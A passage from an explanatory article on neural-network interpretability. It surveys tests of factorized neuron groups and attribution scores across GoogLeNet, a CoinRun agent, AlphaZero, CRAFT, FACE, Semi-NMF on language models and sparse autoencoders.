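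Colin and colleagues did test directions, in six newer networks. They found the directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. For each direction, participants saw a synthetic picture, nine photographs and heatmaps of where the direction was active, then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new photograph. The median scores for the six networks ranged from 71 to 86, where chance was 50. So people can learn what a combination of neurons responds to, at least with nine real examples and a direction learned from more than a million images. A neuron group comes from one image and offers one example. Participants also judged their own understanding poorly, feeling most confident when they described directions from the network with the lowest clicking score. This is a reason to be careful with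 neuron groups that merely look meaningful.

### Later tests of the scores

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether attributions depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a successor of GoogLeNet, with random numbers, working down from the output, and recomputed the pixel heatmaps. The plain gradient changed, as it should. With input times gradient, the pixel version of the formula for group scores, the outline of a bird stayed visible after they had randomized several blocks of layers, because the input contributes that outline. But the pattern of positive and negative values lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were random.

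Group scores keep their signs, so they include the part that proved sensitive to the weights. The maps and pictures depend only on mixed4d and the layers below it. Randomizing every later layer would make the scores meaningless but leave the maps and pictures unchanged, so a convincing map is no evidence that the score beside it is right.

Passing such a test doesn't prove much, either. Binder, Weber and colleagues (*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, 2022) showed that heatmaps of pure noise pass easily. They also blurred parts of photographs to see whether the regions with high attributions really affected the output. Input times gradient did substantially worse on this blurring test than guided backpropagation, which had failed the randomization test. These experiments attributed outputs to pixels, where Olah and colleagues had expected attribution to be less consistent.

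The theory that applies most directly to factorized groups comes from Fel and colleagues, who proved that, for groups in the penultimate layer, activation times gradient achieves the best possible result on three standard measures of faithfulness. The class output is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so deleting a group lowers the output by exactly the group's score. In GoogLeNet this would apply to groups in the last module, mixed5b, because only an averaging step and one set of weights lie between it and the class outputs. The guarantee doesn't extend back to groups in mixed4d.

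A recent experiment with a language model gives some idea of how large the errors can be in a middle layer. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) applied three attribution methods, including activation times gradient (measured from a baseline), to features that a sparse autoencoder found in layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. The attributions explained a small added classifier that used these features to judge whether a film review was positive. They then increased each feature in turn and measured how far the model's output shifted between the words "wonderful" and "awful".

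With a non-linear classifier, the three methods agreed fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. But their correlation with the size of the measured effects was only 0.20 to 0.28, and they did not predict the direction of the effects at all. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right. The design may be partly responsible for the failure, because the attributions explained the added classifier while the effects were measured on the language model itself. Group scores avoid that mismatch because they use the network's own class output. They also explain one image at a time, and Xie and Al-Moubayed found that attributions for single examples predicted direction better than averages over many, though the correlation was still only about 0.1 among active features.

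A more sophisticated method may not solve the problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods whose credits always add up correctly can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a network behaves. One such method is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a neutral input. The theorem doesn't cover activation times gradient, because its credits don't always add up, as the example of f = xy showed. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For example, to learn whether group 1 matters for "Labrador retriever", one would remove its share from the activations of mixed4d and compute the class output again.

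## Do factorized groups hold up when tested, and in other networks?

The most direct way to test whether a group matters is to remove it and run the network again, but Olah and colleagues reported no such test for GoogLeNet. In 2020 a team that included Olah and Carter ran one on a different network, an agent that plays the video game CoinRun. The agent runs and jumps through a randomly generated level, dodging buzzsaws and enemies, and its only reward is for collecting a coin at the end. Besides choosing moves, the network estimates how likely the agent is to finish the level. The team wanted to know which objects raise or lower that estimate.

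### Blinding a game-playing agent

The CoinRun groups differ from those of 2018 in two ways. The team stacked a few thousand game frames into one table, as Deep Feature Factorization does with photographs, so all frames share the same channel factors. For their main interface, they also factorized attributions instead of activations.

The team computed the attributions with integrated gradients, using ten steps from all-zero activations to the layer's actual activations. To avoid negative entries, they put the positive and negative parts in separate rows before factorizing. An attribution of −3 becomes 0 in the positive row and 3 in the negative row.

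Factorizing attributions into only four factors found buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and figures moving right (the agent or an enemy). The team also factorized activations into 16 factors, and the first four of those responded to walls, the end of a platform and the edge of the screen. They concluded that attributions pick out more relevant features. The comparison is informal, though, and buzzsaws, coins and figures moving right appeared among the other 12 activation factors. So the main advantage of attributions seems to be that the relevant features come first when the number of factors is small.

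To test the buzzsaw factor, the team edited the next layer's weights to remove the effect of the factor's direction. If *v* is the direction and *a* the activations at one position, the edited layer behaves as if it received *a* − (*a*·*v* / *v*·*v*) *v*, which is *a* without its component along *v*. They did the same for enemies moving left. Each version of the agent then played 10,000 levels, and the table shows the share of levels it failed, by cause.

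| Version of the agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to buzzsaw factor | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blind to left-moving enemy factor | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Both edits had the effects expected from the factors' labels and almost no others. The extra failures with enemies moving right may be due to enemies changing direction. But the buzzsaw edit did not fully blind the agent to buzzsaws. When the team made buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original agent hit one in 32.20% of levels, so the edit produced only about two fifths of the possible extra failures. Repeating the edit raised this share to about half at most without damaging other abilities. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the factor doesn't include.

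This is good evidence that a factor can matter to a network's behaviour. It is weaker evidence for groups that combine channels, because each direction was close to a single channel. Removing the buzzsaw factor was nearly the same as switching off one of the layer's 32 channels.

Optimized images worked for GoogLeNet, but for this agent they were featureless clouds of colour, and no variation of the method helped. The team instead showed patches of real frames that strongly activate each factor. These revealed that the coin factor also responds to a white square in the top left corner, where the game displays the agent's speed. A factor can therefore represent different things in different parts of the image.

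The factors' interpretability also depended on how many levels the agent had trained on. Two researchers rated sets of eight factors without being told this number. On average, they judged about 20% of the factors interpretable for agents trained on 100 levels and 84% for agents trained on 100,000. Their standards differed a lot. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the factors interpretable and the other 8.75%.

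### Chess positions and weights

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2021) factorized a network that had learned chess by playing against itself, without human games or labels. Each of its 20 blocks has 256 channels on an 8 × 8 grid, one cell per square of the board. They stacked the activations from 10,000 positions into a table of 640,000 rows and computed 36 factors for each block, or 720 in total. As with CoinRun, all inputs share the same factors. Each factor's map lines up with the chessboard, so a reader can compare it with the pieces.

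Some factors have a clear meaning. One in the first block marks squares that a piece can reach by moving up to three squares in one diagonal direction. The network needs several blocks to compute longer moves, because each layer only combines neighbouring squares. A factor in the third block seems to count the opponent's pieces that can move to each square, which would help in judging exchanges. Another appears to mark good moves, such as capturing an undefended queen.

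Most factors in the later blocks remained unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggested that 36 may be the wrong number of factors, that activations deep in the network may no longer correspond to the board squares they are aligned with, or that some factors are too complex to understand without the earlier ones. Their interpretations held in most of the randomly chosen positions they displayed, but they considered none definitive without a quantitative test, ideally one that changes the input. In AlphaZero, factorization found meaningful patterns outside photographs, but it may stop working in the later blocks, where the computation is most interesting.

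*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea of neuron groups to weights, which, unlike activations, don't depend on the input. Its best example is a set of six neurons in GoogLeNet that respond where fine texture meets a smooth area. The weights connecting these neurons to an earlier layer reduce largely to two factors, one for fine texture and one for smoothness, which the six neurons combine in different spatial patterns. Unlike the 2018 groups, these factors describe how the network is built and apply to every photograph.

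Voss and colleagues named three drawbacks, the first of which is that a factor can be polysemantic. Some boundary-detecting neurons respond both to a change from fine to smooth texture and to the reverse, and factorizing the weights of such a neuron puts the detectors for both changes into one factor.

Another drawback is that factors no longer align with the activation function. ReLU acts on each channel separately, so the sum of a mixture of channels isn't enough to determine ReLU's output. For example, suppose a factor adds two channels whose values before ReLU are 3 and −1. Applying ReLU to each channel gives 3 and 0, which sum to 3, but applying it to their sum gives 2.

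Finally, if each neuron gets its own factors, nobody can combine the results into a picture of the whole network without translating them back into neurons. The groups in "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" (2018) have the same problem, because each photograph gets its own factors.

### Sharing groups across a class

*CRAFT* avoids this problem within one class of images. It collects the photographs that a classifier assigns to a class, rightly or wrongly, and computes one set of factors from crops of them. In one example, a classifier mistakes an astronaut on the moon for a shovel. The two most influential factors respond to dirt and to ski pants, which are common in photographs of people shovelling snow.

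*CRAFT* adds three things to plain NMF. The first is a way to split a factor that mixes several concepts. Such factors may occur near the output, where a classifier merges everything that belongs to the same class. *CRAFT* takes the 10% of crops in which the factor is strongest and factorizes their activations in an earlier layer.

The second is a measure of importance that doesn't use gradients. The program multiplies each factor's weight by a random number between 0 and 1, runs the rest of the network on the altered activations, and repeats this many times. A factor's importance, its total Sobol index, is the share of the output's variance that would remain on average if all the other factors were fixed. For the earlier example f = xy, with x and y varying independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, each index is 4/7. The two sum to more than 1 because both include the interaction between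 x and y.

The third is a heatmap for each factor. Averaging over positions discarded location, but the program can recover it by calculating how the factor's weight depends on the pixels.

The developers then tested whether the explanations help people predict a classifier's decisions. Participants studied images with the classifier's answers and an explanation, then guessed its answers for new images. The utility score divides their accuracy by the accuracy of people who saw no explanations, so a score of 1 means the explanations did not improve accuracy.

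| Task | *CRAFT* | Same, without heatmaps | Best ordinary heatmap method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 1.53 | 1.38 | 1.34 |
| Leaves | 1.15 | 1.12 | 1.13 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 0.87 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

On the first task, where the classifier had a bias for participants to discover, accuracy rose from 62% to 94%. The 2018 article lacked this kind of evidence. On the leaf task, the advantage over ordinary heatmaps was negligible. On the fox task, participants did worse with the explanations than without them, and no other method helped either.

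In a separate experiment on splitting factors, participants saw five crops and had to find the one that came from a different factor. Splitting raised accuracy from 61% to 67% among 37 lay people and from 70% to 75% among 36 experts, but only the lay people's improvement was statistically significant. So the factors are fairly coherent, and splitting them helps a little.

*FACE*, published in October 2025, tested whether a classifier still gives the same answer when the factors replace its activations. It took images that a ResNet-34 network classified correctly, rebuilt their activations from 25 factors and ran the network's last layer on the result. With factors from *CRAFT*, accuracy for the class "train" fell from 100% to 40%. The factors evidently left out part of the activations that the network needed to recognize that class.

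Their solution adds a second term to what the factorization minimizes:

½ × squared error of HW + λ × KL(predictions from A, predictions from HW)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The constant λ sets how much the predictions count relative to the activations. With the KL term, the rebuilt activations kept all the correct answers in the same test.

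The improvement in the full set of probabilities varied between networks. On ImageNet images, the divergence fell from 0.400 to 0.221 for MobileNetV2, but only from 0.240 to 0.220 for ResNet-34, where the error in the activations rose from 0.451 to 0.497. *FACE* also did better when the developers deleted the most important factors and measured how quickly accuracy dropped, scoring 0.891 against 0.752 on ResNet-34. Some advantage on such tests is expected, because the method optimizes for the classifier's predictions, which the tests measure. The developers didn't test the factors with people, so it is unclear whether the new ones are harder to understand. For rabbits, for example, the most important factor changed from the head to the fur.

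### Groups of neurons in language models

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) applied the approach to language models in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*. They factorized activations from the MLP layers, which process each token (a word or part of a word) separately. Tokens from a collection of texts take the place of positions in an image. Because these activations can be negative, the researchers used Semi-NMF, a relaxed version of NMF. They also set all but the largest entries of each factor to zero, which leaves a small group of neurons. The work appeared at the language-processing conference ACL 2026 as *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*.

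The main test was steering, in which the researchers gave a model the words "I think that", amplified one factor and let the model continue. They tried seven strengths in both directions with eight continuations each, or 112 continuations per factor. GPT-4o-mini scored how well the text expressed the factor's supposed concept and how fluent it was, and the researchers used the score from the best setting. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the factors beat sparse autoencoders in every layer tested. They often matched or beat a method that computes a direction from example sentences written for the concept.

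The setup of the comparison somewhat favours factorization. Shafran and colleagues tested all 100 of their own factors but only a random 100 from each large public sparse autoencoder, and they acknowledged that the small autoencoders they trained might improve with more tuning. On the other test, recognizing sentences about a concept, the factors did about as well as the public autoencoders. The researchers used at most 400 factors, so it is unknown whether the method works with thousands.

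An experiment with the days of the week gives the clearest evidence that combinations of neurons matter. The factors for the seven days share a core of neurons, and each also has neurons of its own. Amplifying the core in GPT-2 Large raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0 points. Amplifying the neurons specific to Thursday raised the score of "Thursday" by 4.5 points and lowered most of the others. In the CoinRun result, by contrast, the factors were almost single channels. But the day factors come from many texts, and factorizing one sentence might not have separated the core from the rest.

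### A few groups for one input, or thousands for all

Sparse autoencoders can be written in the same form as NMF, with one matrix of features and one of weights that combine them. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) classes both as dictionary learning, along with clustering and PCA. NMF keeps the explanation small by using few neuron groups, any of which may be active anywhere, while a sparse autoencoder has far more features than the layer has channels but is trained to use only a few at a time.

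According to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026), the number of features ranges from two to over 100 times the number of channels. For mixed4d, that would be from 1,056 to more than 52,800 features, whereas the 2018 example had six groups.

In principle, each feature in the large set keeps its meaning from one input to the next, so the set suits questions about the network as a whole, such as whether a dataset has given it hidden biases. The set can also have separate features for whiskers and fur, even if every kitten in a photograph has both, because other training images show fur without whiskers. A factorization of that photograph alone lacks those examples.

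But the autoencoder needs a great deal of training data, and a set of over 100,000 features is too large to label by hand, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels. There can also be too many active features to take in. If 60 were active at each of mixed4d's 196 positions, one photograph would produce 11,760 entries. A few groups give a better overview of a single image, and they need no training beyond a quick factorization.

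*Archetypal SAE* (2025) provides the most direct comparison in vision models, measuring how accurately each method rebuilds the activations of four large networks at a given level of sparsity. Sparse autoencoders achieved a better trade-off than two relaxed versions of NMF. The result shows that autoencoders describe large datasets more efficiently, but not that people understand them better, and it does not cover groups fitted to one image.

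The large set is not unique either. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can learn substantially different features if they start from different random numbers, just as NMF can have several solutions. *Archetypal SAE* proposed reducing this variation by tying the features more closely to the data. However, *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes the reported stability to the way it was tested. The runs shared their starting features, so they could agree at the end without having converged. The similarity measure also did not subtract the average of the data, which makes any features close to that average look alike.

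*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the instability to the autoencoder's encoder, which estimates in one step which features are active. Its method replaces the encoder with a search for the best non-negative weights for each input, with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero. The method alternates this search with updates to the features. Apart from the penalty and some refinements, this is the old alternating procedure for NMF, but with many more features, whose entries can be negative.

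In a simulation with 3,072 known features, searching for the weights raised their correlation with the true ones from 0.833 to 0.975 without changing the autoencoder's learned features. With 12,288 features, most of which the autoencoder had failed to learn, the correlation rose only from 0.157 to 0.168. Using the search throughout training solved this problem too.

On real vision and language models, the features agreed 17.6% better between runs than the average of six types of sparse autoencoder, and the weights agreed 35.9% better. Agreement between runs doesn't guarantee that the features are right. In the simulations, agreement correlated strongly with correctness (0.90 for the features), but this can't be checked in a real network, because its true features aren't known.
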